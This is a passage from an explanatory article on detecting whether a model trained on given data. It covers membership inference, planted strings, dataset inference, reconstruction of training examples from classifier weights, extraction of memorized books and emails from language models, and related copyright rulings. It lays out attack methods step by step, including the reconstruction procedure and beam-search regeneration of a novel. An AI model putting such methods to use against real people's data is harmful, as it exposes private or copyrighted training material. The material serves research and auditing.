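The gap exists mainly because the two sets choose their non-members differently. WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and its non-members from pages dated after the start of 2023. Researchers can use it without knowing a developer's training data, since any model trained between those dates could have seen only the older pages. But a detector can then succeed by telling old pages from new ones.

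Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how easy that is. They wrote "blind" attacks that never consult a model. One of them extracts all the dates in a WikiMIA passage and calls the passage a member if none is from 2023 or later. It caught 52.3% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, while the best published attack on an actual model caught 43.2%. A simple classifier trained on word counts caught 94.7%. In all, they beat the best reported attacks on eight test sets, including these:

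| Test set | Measure | Best attack using a model | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA, excerpts from books | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI, captioned images | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Research papers, all earlier months against one later month | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
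| Research papers, two adjacent months | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

For the papers from all earlier months, Das and colleagues only had to look at the years in the citations. A paper that cited nothing from 2022 or later was always a member. Even adjacent months differed. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or a label for submissions to a particular conference. The attacks that do query a model may still detect some real membership, but scores on these test sets can't show that they do.

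Duan and colleagues measured the effect of the dates directly. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text with a separate test portion, so they could draw members and non-members from the same source. They ran five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters. The best AUC was about 0.72 on code from GitHub and below 0.6 on every other kind of text. On Wikipedia, the attack that subtracts a second model's loss did best, with an AUC of 0.579. They then kept the Wikipedia members, all from before March 2020, and replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The AUC of the same attack on the same model rose to 0.796.

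Duan and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to training for about one pass over an enormous dataset, and partly to the repetitiveness of language. In Wikipedia texts that were not in the training data, on average about a third of the seven-word sequences still appeared somewhere in it, compared with 77% for code. When they kept only non-members with an overlap of at most 20%, the best AUC on GitHub code rose from 0.69 to 0.91 for the largest model, because these texts were unusually unlike the training data. They warn against building tests this way.

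The overlap also makes it less clear what counts as a member. If someone changes one word of a training document, the result is technically a non-member, though it contains nearly all the same information. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single random token in members, the loss attack flagged none of the altered texts, even at a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members. An auditor looking for leaked private information would want the altered texts flagged.

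One way to reduce the problem of differing dates is to compare two versions of the same article. Hallinan and colleagues did this with Wikipedia summaries from the end of 2016 and their revised versions from 2024 or later. This removes most differences of topic, though the revised version may still mention newer events. They also used sets like WikiMIA, while acknowledging that these have the date problem, because there are few alternatives for commercial models with secret training data.

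### Why the false positive rate is out of reach

A fair test on an open model gives the error rate for that model only. To measure the rate that matters in court, the accuser would have to retrain the model in question without the disputed text, which an outsider cannot do. Zhang and colleagues examine three substitutes for retraining and reject all three as proof.

The most common substitute is to run the test on texts that the model can't have seen, usually because they are newer. Apart from the problem with dates, this measures how often the test wrongly flags other texts, rather than how often it would flag the disputed text across possible training runs that excluded it. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, models trained without the disputed text have a loss of 0 on it in half of all runs and 1 in the other half, and always have a loss of 1 on other unseen texts. A test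 that flags losses below 0.5 would then have a measured false positive rate of zero on the other texts, but a true rate of 50% on the disputed one.

Comparing texts from just before and just after the model's training cutoff reduces the difference in dates between the two groups, but it tests only texts from around that time. The developer may have last collected a newspaper's articles a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the paper's articles assumed to be in the training data were actually there. The developer may also have added newer material later. Recent articles have also had less time to spread across the web, so the model is less likely to have memorized them.

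An author could instead compare the published text with unpublished drafts, the kind of comparison suggested in *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024). Zhang and colleagues object that a final version usually differs in quality from its drafts, and that publication changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and could equally have picked Leo Osborne. A developer who removed every line of her books from its training data would still have trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. The model would therefore assign the published text a much higher probability than the same text about Leo Osborne, and the test would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the books.

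This is a strong argument against using membership inference alone as proof, but not against using it for other purposes. Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference for testing privacy defences, where researchers control the training data, and for narrowing a long list of candidates before a more careful check. A developer can also contest an accusation in other ways, including by forging a training record. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers how one might refute a membership claim.

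### Planting random strings

The accuser can avoid the problem by adding randomness before publication, as the news site in the first section did by giving each article a random nine-digit number. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the publisher draws the string uniformly from a set of N candidates, and the model is independent of the draw, the chance that the real string ranks among the k lowest losses is at most k/N. This is because, in any fixed model, at most k candidates can occupy the k lowest ranks, and the real string is equally likely to be any of the N. The bound holds however unusual the model is and whatever else it trained on.

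The independence condition rules out strings that people will quote or discuss. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a meaningless string in a web page's code, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. But a developer who keeps only the visible text will discard the string along with the rest of the code.

The model must also have memorized the string. In the fine-tuning experiment by Tan and colleagues described in the previous section, an adapter stored only 4.5 bits of a random number that appeared once, so the best p-value the publisher could expect is about 1 in 23. To get stronger evidence, a publisher can repeat the string or combine weak evidence from many articles. Suppose it gives 1,000 articles independent random numbers, and 600 of the real numbers have a lower loss than the median candidate. If the model had never trained on the numbers, the expected count would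 be 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. The probability of a count at least as high as 600, which is more than six standard deviations above the mean, would be below one in a billion.

Watermarking spreads the random signal throughout the text. The publisher uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favours words from one of them. A model trained on enough of this text will tend to favour the same words. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which researchers detected the effect with high confidence when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. However, the publisher has to alter its wording, and neither watermarks nor planted strings can help with a book published without them.

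### Testing a whole collection

Maini and colleagues use dataset inference to test whether a developer trained on an entire dataset, such as an author's collected works. The test needs a second set of texts that come from the same source but that the developer can't have used. The analyst runs many weak membership attacks on both sets, combines their scores, and tests whether the average differs between the sets. Maini and colleagues expect the author to have access only to the model's answers, so they propose that a trusted third party with access to its probabilities run the test.

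A small advantage on each document can add up. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.55 means that their averages are about 0.18 standard deviations apart. A gap that small is almost useless for judging one document. But with 1,000 documents in each set, the difference between the two averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of only about 0.045. The expected difference is about four times that, which gives a p-value of about 1 in 30,000. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) similarly combine scores from paragraphs into scores for documents and collections. They conclude that membership inference works on language models, but only with multiple documents.

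Pooling amplifies every difference between the two sets, including those unrelated to training. If the unused texts score 0.18 standard deviations lower only because they are slightly newer or less polished, the test will give the same p-value of 1 in 30,000 even if the developer did not train on the other set. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) notes that a matching second set may be impossible to get, for example because the source of the original texts is no longer available.

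A publisher who plans ahead can create a matching set by writing 2,000 articles, posting a random half and keeping the other half private. The two halves differ only by chance. But other websites may quote or summarize the posted articles, and a model trained on those pages could predict the posted half better even if it never trained on the articles themselves.

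## Can training examples be computed back from the weights?

Data reconstruction is the attempt to recover training examples the analyst doesn't already have. An analyst can sometimes get a language model to repeat its training text word for word, but a classifier outputs only labels or scores, so the analyst has to reconstruct its training examples from the weights.

An analyst can't recover the training data by reversing the training steps, because each gradient depends on intermediate weights that the file doesn't contain. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for certain classifiers that doesn't need those intermediate weights. After long training, the weights of these classifiers nearly satisfy an equation that involves only the training examples and the final weights.

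### Training towards a maximum margin

A network with weights θ sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1, by computing a number Φ(θ; x) from each input x and predicting the class that matches its sign. If y is the correct label, the product yΦ(θ; x) is positive when the prediction is right. The loss on the example is ln(1 + e^(−yΦ)), which shrinks as the product grows.

Once the network gets every training example right, scaling up all its weights makes every loss smaller. The weights therefore keep growing for as long as training continues, while the proportions between them settle. A theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describes where they settle. Up to scale, the weights approach a stationary point of this problem:

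minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

At a stationary point, the weights satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the most important of which is

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here ∇Φ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. Each multiplier λᵢ is positive or zero, and it is zero unless yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) equals 1.

The equation is easiest to understand for a linear classifier without a bias term, where Φ(θ; x) = θ·x. The gradient is then x itself, so the weights are a weighted sum of training points, with a minus sign for the negative class. Only points on the margin, those nearest the decision boundary, appear in the sum. The other points have a multiplier of zero, so the equation contains no information about them. Haim and colleagues therefore expect to recover only examples on the margin.

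The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps and a homogeneous network, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for input t, are homogeneous if they have no skip connections and no bias terms after the first layer.

### The attack step by step

The analyst knows θ and searches for examples and multipliers that satisfy the equation:

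1. Choose a number of candidates at least twice as large as the training set could be. Label half of them +1 and half −1, which provides enough of each label however the real data divide.
2. Fill every candidate with random noise and give it a random multiplier between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the sum on the right-hand side of the equation and its squared distance from θ. Add penalties for negative multipliers and for pixel values outside the valid range.
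4. Reduce this total by gradient descent on the candidates and multipliers, leaving θ fixed. Haim and colleagues used 100,000 steps.
5. Repeat with different settings. They made 100 runs per network.

Surplus candidates do no harm, because they can end up as duplicates or with a multiplier of zero.

Counting equations and unknowns gives some reason to expect this to work. The main network for colour photographs had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and about 4.1 million weights, each of which supplies one equation. Its training set of 500 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, contained about 1.5 million pixel values. There were more equations than unknowns, though this doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

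Haim and colleagues first tried the attack on 20 points on a circle with alternating labels, and recovered all 20 with a little noise. An older method, model inversion, searches for inputs that maximize or minimize the network's output. It found only seven. On images, it produced blurry averages of a class, which give little evidence of which pictures the developer used.

The main experiment used two networks, each trained on 500 images. One was trained to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs, and the other to tell odd from even handwritten digits in MNIST. The 45 best reconstructions from each network are noisy but closely resemble particular training images. The good reconstructions came from examples on the margin, as the theory predicts.

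Haim and colleagues describe the recovered part of the training set as large, but don't say how many images it contains. In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) recovered 40 images, or 8%, from a similar network trained on 500 photographs in two classes. They counted an image as recovered if its reconstruction scored at least 0.4 on SSIM, a measure of image similarity on which identical images score 1.

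Haim and colleagues also used the real training set to find the matches. Their 100 runs produced 100,000 candidates, some of which were noise, and for each training image they averaged the most similar candidates. This shows that the weights contain information about the training images, but someone without the training set couldn't have found the matches this way.

The networks were also unusual in that their first-layer weights started about a hundred times closer to zero than is common, and training lasted a million passes over the data. The attack worked about as well after 10,000 passes, and it also worked with small training batches. The reconstructions were poorer with ordinary starting weights.

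### More classes, other losses and larger photographs

Buzaglo and colleagues extended the attack to networks that choose among many classes. They replaced Φ with the gap between the output for the correct class and the highest output for any other class. They recovered 101 images from a ten-class network trained on 500 photographs, compared with 40 from the two-class network. They suggest that a network with more classes has more examples near a boundary.

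They also found a version of the equation that doesn't depend on the margin theorem. Many developers train with weight decay, which adds a penalty of (c/2)‖θ‖² to the loss for some small number c. When training has converged, the gradient of the total is zero, so

θ = −(1/c) Σ ℓ′ᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

where ℓ′ᵢ is the rate at which the loss on example i changes with the network's output. This has the same form as before, with ℓ′ᵢ in the role of the multiplier, and it holds for other losses, including the squared error that developers use to predict quantities. The examples that the network fits worst were the easiest to recover. Weight decay also made the attack work with ordinary starting weights and on a small convolutional network, a type on which Haim and colleagues had failed.

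Reconstruction is much harder with larger training sets. With 10 training images, Buzaglo and colleagues could recover all of them from fairly narrow networks. With 500 images in two classes, they never recovered more than 8% from networks of up to 1,000 units per layer. They recovered some images at lower quality from their largest training set, which had 5,000 images, but that network had layers of 10,000 units and about 131 million weights, or 26,000 per image. Large language models instead have many training tokens per weight. Buzaglo and colleagues also say they didn't test skip connections, which transformers have.

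*Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (Oz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) applied the attack to a more realistic kind of model. In transfer learning, a developer runs images through a large public network, which turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and trains only a small classifier on the embeddings. Oz and colleagues trained such classifiers on 100 photographs, either of plants and animals or of food, at 224 by 224 pixels. Most of the two-class models classified more than 95% of new images correctly.

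The analyst first recovers embeddings from the classifier's weights, then searches for an image that the public network would turn into each embedding. A classifier with about 385,000 weights could hardly determine the 15 million pixel values in 100 such photographs, but their embeddings contain only 76,800 numbers. The image search has to supply the remaining detail, and its success depends on the public network. With the public networks ViT and DINO, many results clearly resemble the originals. For embeddings from a network called CLIP, Oz and colleagues used an image generator, which produces natural-looking pictures even when the embedding is inaccurate. Some of those pictures match the original only in the kind of thing they show.

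Oz and colleagues also tried to select good candidates without the training set. Each classifier gave 25,000 to 50,000 candidate embeddings, and turning one into an image took half an hour, so converting them all would take roughly one and a half to three years on one processor. They grouped similar candidates into clusters and converted only one representative of each. This makes the attack more practical for an outsider, who still needs some reason to believe that a plausible image was in the training data.

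### Other data that give the same weights

The equation can have more than one solution, even for a linear classifier without a bias term. Suppose the training set is (1, 0) labelled + and (−1, 0) labelled −. The smallest weights that give both points a margin of at least 1 are θ = (1, 0). Now suppose it is (1, 1) labelled + and (−1, 1) labelled −. The two requirements are θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ 1 and θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that meet both are again (1, 0). With multipliers of ½, the equation checks out:

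½ × (1, 1) − ½ × (−1, 1) = (1, 0)

Replacing the second coordinate of both points with 1,000 would make no difference either. An analyst who has only the weights can't tell which of these datasets the developer used.

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Prior, No Leakage* that the same problem affects two-layer ReLU networks. A ReLU unit is either off or linear, so when a point moves without switching any unit on or off, ∇Φ changes linearly. An analyst can therefore replace an example x with the two points x + v and x − v, give each half the multiplier, and get the same sum. The analyst can also replace two examples with a weighted average of them if they have the same label and switch on the same units. If the training examples don't span the whole input space, there is a direction perpendicular to all of them, and points can move any distance along it without changing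 the network's output, so false training sets can lie arbitrarily far from the true one. The examples never span the space when there are fewer of them than values per example, as with 500 photographs of 3,072 values each.

Haim and colleagues acknowledged that nothing guaranteed a unique solution, and that they couldn't fully explain why their search arrived at real images. Refael and colleagues attribute this to prior knowledge, since the search began with values on a suitable scale and penalized impossible pixels. To test this, they trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin and started the search at various distances. All the runs satisfied the equation about equally well, but the reconstructions got worse the further the starting distance was from 1. They also trained on photographs with a constant added to every pixel. Adding 0.5 left only vague features in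 the reconstructions, and adding 5 made the attack fail completely.

An experiment by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, supports the objection. They ran the original attack on a network trained on 500 images. As the attack ran, the candidates satisfied the equation better and better, but their similarity to the training images rose and then fell. An analyst who tracked only how well the candidates satisfied the equation would have continued past the best result.

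Refael and colleagues suggest that developers could protect their data by adding a secret constant to it, but concede that an attacker might infer the constant from the model. They also argue that longer training makes the attack less reliable, because when the weights satisfy the equation more exactly, false solutions can lie further from the real training data. Haim and colleagues had found that longer training improved their reconstructions. Both may be right, because an attacker who knows the range of pixel values can rule out many of the distant solutions.

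The recovered photographs are still real, but the objection matters for an accuser who has no training set to compare them with. Refael and colleagues cite a study by Runkel and colleagues in which the attack produced plausible images that were never in the training data. The clustering method relies on agreement between runs, which is weaker evidence if all the runs started from similar values. Tables of medical or financial records would probably be even harder to verify, because a false record can look as plausible as a true one. A dishonest developer could also exploit this ambiguity by listing false data in a training record.

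### When the weights determine the data

Shen and colleagues looked for networks in which the equation has only one solution. They studied two-layer networks whose units raise their input to a power α, and found that the answer depends on α:

- For α = 1, the weights determine only the sum Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ, as in the linear example.
- For α = 2, they determine only the matrix Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. With equal labels and multipliers, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same matrix as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), up to rounding.
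- For α of 3 or more, they almost always determine every example on the margin, provided that the network is wide enough and the examples are linearly independent and have length 1.

The third result shows that weights can identify training data in principle, but its conditions are demanding. For inputs with d values and α = 3, the network needs at least d(d + 1)/2 hidden units, which is 55 for inputs with 10 values and about 4.7 million for a small colour photograph. The theorem also requires the margin examples to span the whole input space, which excludes the case where Refael and colleagues found arbitrarily distant solutions. It doesn't cover ReLU units.

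Loo and colleagues showed that an analyst who knows the initial weights can recover the entire training set in the limit of infinite network width, where training barely changes each weight. In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026), Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues prove a result for finite widths in a simpler model, where the first layer stays at its random initial values and training changes only the last layer. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability every training example has a reconstruction closer to it than the smallest distance between any two training examples.

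The required network width depends partly on the fourth power of a ratio. This ratio is the combined size of all the multipliers divided by a lower limit on the size of any one of them. It is at least the number of training examples, so for 100 examples its fourth power is at least 100 million. The guarantee therefore probably applies only to networks much wider than those in the experiments, which used 10 or 100 photographs.

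The required width falls if the data lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the input. Tansley and colleagues show how to find that subspace. Without weight decay, each update to the first layer is a combination of training inputs, so an analyst can find the subspace from the total change in that layer's weights. In a test with 100 artificial points that had 60 coordinates but occupied 30 dimensions, using the subspace roughly halved the width needed for a good reconstruction. The method requires the initial weights, which an analyst has if the developer fine-tuned a public model.

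Like the experiments by Refael and colleagues, both 2026 theorems indicate that prior knowledge matters, because they assume the analyst knows the length of every training example. Knowing that all points have length 1 would also settle the linear example, because it rules out (1, 1), which has length 1.41.

### When only one example is missing

Computing missing training examples from the weights is much easier for an analyst who already has most of the training data. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker who knows the weights, the training algorithm and every training example except one. The paper calls this attacker unrealistic, but a defence that works against it will also work against weaker attackers. Differential privacy implicitly assumes the same attacker.

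For simple models such as linear and logistic regression, the attacker can calculate the missing example exactly. Suppose a developer fits a line, prediction = ax + b, by minimizing the sum of ½(prediction − y)². At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Each example's gradient is (prediction − y) × x for the slope a, and (prediction − y) for the intercept b. If the known examples' gradients add up to −6 for a and −2 for b, the missing example must contribute 6 and 2. Its error, prediction − y, is therefore 2, its x is 6 / 2 = 3, and its y is the prediction at x = 3 minus 2.

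The same calculation could help check whether a developer has listed all the training data for such a model. If the gradients of the listed examples don't add up to zero, the list is wrong or training stopped early. But if two or more examples are missing, the remainder gives only the sum of their gradients, which many different sets of examples could produce.

Neural networks don't allow an exact solution of this kind, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network, the reconstructor, to estimate the missing example. The attacker trains many models on the known data plus one extra example, which differs for each model, and trains the reconstructor to output that example from the model's weights. The attacker then gives the reconstructor the real model's weights. On classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, including one with 55,000 weights, the reconstructor produced accurate images of the missing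 example. Knowing the initial weights improved the results considerably, but the attacker didn't need to know the random choice of batches.

Differential privacy stopped the attack even at values of ε too large to prevent membership inference by an equally well-informed attacker. This fits the fact that reconstructing a photograph takes far more information than the one bit needed to choose between two candidates. Balle and colleagues prove that, for examples with d values, an ε that grows more slowly than d prevents reconstruction as long as the attacker doesn't already know too much about the missing example.

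## Which training texts can a language model be made to repeat?

Extraction means prompting a language model to repeat its training text. In the usual test, the analyst takes a passage that may have been in the training data, gives the model the first part (the prefix), and checks whether it continues with the exact words that follow (the suffix). This is a form of detection, because the analyst must already have the passage. Extraction can also reveal texts the analyst has never seen. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that recovered large amounts of training data from GPT-2, an early language model, by querying it repeatedly with different openings. Other attacks obtained people's names, addresses and phone numbers.

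### The probability of a passage

Developers commonly run the test with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that this can miss text that users would see. In one of their examples, the Pythia model with 12 billion parameters got the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix right. The correct 37th token was only its second choice, so the greedy output diverged from the suffix and never returned to it. But many services pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability. With that sampling, the model would produce the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

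Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability that the model will produce the suffix. It is the product of the probabilities of the correct tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token given the prefix, p₂ is that of the second given the prefix and the first, and so on. An analyst who has the weights can get all 50 probabilities by running the model once over the complete passage, without sampling anything. Hayes and colleagues checked the calculation by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the results matched.

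Suppose each correct token has a probability of 0.9. The probability p of the whole 50-token suffix is then 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so it takes about 194 samples on average to see it once. The chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 90% chance takes about 446 samples. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the suffix appears in 61% of samples. At 0.5 per token, it appears less than once in a quadrillion samples. If one token has a probability of 0.001 and the other 49 stay at 0.9, p falls to about 1 in 175,000.

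Hayes and colleagues applied this to 10,000 Enron emails from the Pythia models' training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the model with 2.8 billion parameters. With enough samples, the share rose to 9.04%. It could go no higher because the method sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a suffix containing any less probable token could never appear. Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. It extracted more emails from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model than from the similar GPT-Neo, but repeated sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo.

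### Two hundred books, fourteen models

Copyright law generally judges infringement one work at a time, while most extraction studies report averages over random passages. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured extraction separately for each of 200 books on 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. Cooper and colleagues picked 100 at random, and the other 100 included popular books, obscure books, and works by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

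They moved a 100-token window through each book, 10 characters at a time, and at each position computed the probability of the last 50 tokens (the suffix) given the first 50. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 windows. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted suffix.

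Most of the models could be made to repeat little or none of most of the books. But for Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was about 96.3% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively complete for *1984*. An average would have hidden these two cases, since only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages were extractable from that model.

The table compares coverage at two stricter thresholds for *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. All three models had trained on Books3.

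| Model | *Harry Potter*, probability at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Models of similar size also differed in how much of the same book they memorized. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, but 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B. DeepSeek's and Qwen's developers haven't disclosed whether they used Books3, so part of this gap may come from the training data. Whether a model trained on Books3 can't explain the differences among the Llama models, because they all did. Newer versions typically memorized more of a given book than older ones of about the same size.

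The analyst supplies 50 tokens of the real text for every suffix, so high coverage doesn't mean that a user could easily obtain the book. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to regenerate *Harry Potter* starting from only its first few words, feeding the output of Llama 3.1 70B back in as the next prompt. They used beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they inserted the next chapter heading themselves. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. They call this an extreme case that isn't representative of most of the books they tested.

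*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) extends extraction tests to four commercially deployed models and notes that extraction doesn't always succeed.

### What makes a text extractable

One of the main reasons a model can be made to repeat a text is that the text appeared many times in its training data. Hayes and colleagues found that the more often a phone number appeared in the Pythia models' training data, the easier it was to extract. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested had all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations that many websites have copied.

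Larger models also repeat more of their training text. Greedy decoding extracted 0.76% of the Enron emails from the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and 3.07% from the one with 12 billion. But this doesn't hold for every work. At the 50% threshold, the small Pythia model had higher coverage of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B.

Distinctive wording probably makes a text easier to extract for two reasons. Unusual texts tend to take up more of a model's capacity, as the second section described. A distinctive prefix also points to a single text, while an opening such as "Thank you for your email" has thousands of continuations in the training data, and the model divides its probability among them. Longer prefixes can help for the same reason. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened the prefix from 50 to 800 tokens, the coverage of *Beloved* for Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly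 80%.

### How strong is a verbatim match as evidence?

A membership score only indicates that a text is somewhat more probable than expected. A long verbatim match is much harder to explain without training on the text, because the model has to get so many tokens right. Cooper and colleagues tested this by running their method on Phi 4, which hadn't trained on whole copyrighted books, and by testing Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended.

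Neither test extracted any text unique to the books. For one of the 2025 novels, excluding its copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most probable of about 62,000 suffixes had a roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated. The threshold for counting a suffix as extracted was 1 in 1,000, which is 10 trillion times higher. Cooper and colleagues could therefore have used a lower threshold, and they treat their results as a lower bound on memorization.

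Zhang and colleagues object to membership tests because the accuser can't retrain the accused model without the disputed text. That objection applies here too, and four new books and one other model can't establish an exact error rate. But while a small difference between old and new books would be enough to mislead a membership test, it could hardly account for a factor of 10 trillion.

Shorter or more formulaic texts give weaker evidence. Hayes and colleagues compared the Enron emails with 10,000 emails that Pythia had never seen. They found that 4.4% of the Enron emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 samples, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones. A model can complete a predictable text, such as a standard legal notice, without having memorized it. If an unrelated model also gives the passage a high probability, reproducing it isn't good evidence of training on the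 disputed work.

Extracting a passage shows that the model trained on those words, but not which copy of them it trained on. Phi 4 reproduced four short parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, but these included passages from the King James Bible and a quotation from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, both of which are widely quoted online. The source is unclear even for the regenerated *Harry Potter*. Cooper and colleagues note that the Books3 copy differs from it in having British spellings such as "Mum", so the model may have learned the text partly from another edition. Quotations scattered across the web plausibly explain a few famous lines, but they are a much worse explanation for a whole novel.

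Failure to extract a text is very weak evidence that the developer didn't train on it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on Books3, yet about 99.4% of random Books3 passages were not extractable with 50-token prefixes. The analyst may have used too short a prefix, or the model may have learned from the passage without storing enough of it to repeat it. The developer of a commercial service may also have blocked the prompt, which affects the output users see without changing the weights.

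### Do the weights contain a copy?

In copyright cases, extraction is also relevant to whether the weights are a copy of the work. If they are, anyone who distributes the model may also be distributing the work, and Cooper and colleagues note that a court could order the model destroyed. They argue that under US law Llama 3.1 70B may be a derivative work of *Harry Potter*, though US courts had not been receptive to that kind of argument. They also think class actions are poorly suited to such claims, because a model may have memorized one author's book and almost nothing of another's.

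GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, and the Regional Court in Munich ruled on the case on 11 November 2025. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics, but they disputed what the weights contained. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests, such as asking for the words of a named song. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that the court found these outputs too extensive and complex to be a coincidence, and that GEMA didn't have to identify where in the model each part was stored. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports that the court considered the weights a reproduction of the lyrics even if they stored them only as probability values. The court also held that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining covers temporary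 analysis but not lasting copies in a model.

OpenAI has appealed. It argues that its models don't store copies of their training data but learn statistical relationships and use them to generate new text (Deutschlandfunk, *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten*, 2026). But a model can do both, because relationships that give every correct next word of a song a probability close to 1 are enough to reproduce the song. If the prompt contains only the title and the system doesn't look up the lyrics elsewhere, they must come from the weights.

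The same court later ruled against Suno, which offers a music generator, over six well-known compositions. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* reports that GEMA had entered each song's lyrics, title and style but nothing about its melody or harmony, and that the court recognized original elements of the music in the output. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a work inexactly.

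A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty, a picture agency, complained that Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's photographs. Stability didn't deny copying them during training but said none of the copying took place in the UK. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty struggled to establish what had happened where, partly because Stability had kept limited records, and eventually dropped the claim. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. According to Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, the court held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and found that Stable Diffusion had never contained or stored any of Getty's works.

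The Suno ruling and the London one dealt with different claims, though The Freelance presents the first as directly contradicting the second. As the law firm Burges Salmon notes, Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its pictures, so the High Court didn't have to settle a dispute about memorization.

Getty's appeal concerns whether an infringing copy must contain a copy of the work. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still referred to the appeal as current on 23 November. If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy in the UK even if nobody can extract anything from it, and proof of how the developer trained it would matter more than the contents of the weights.

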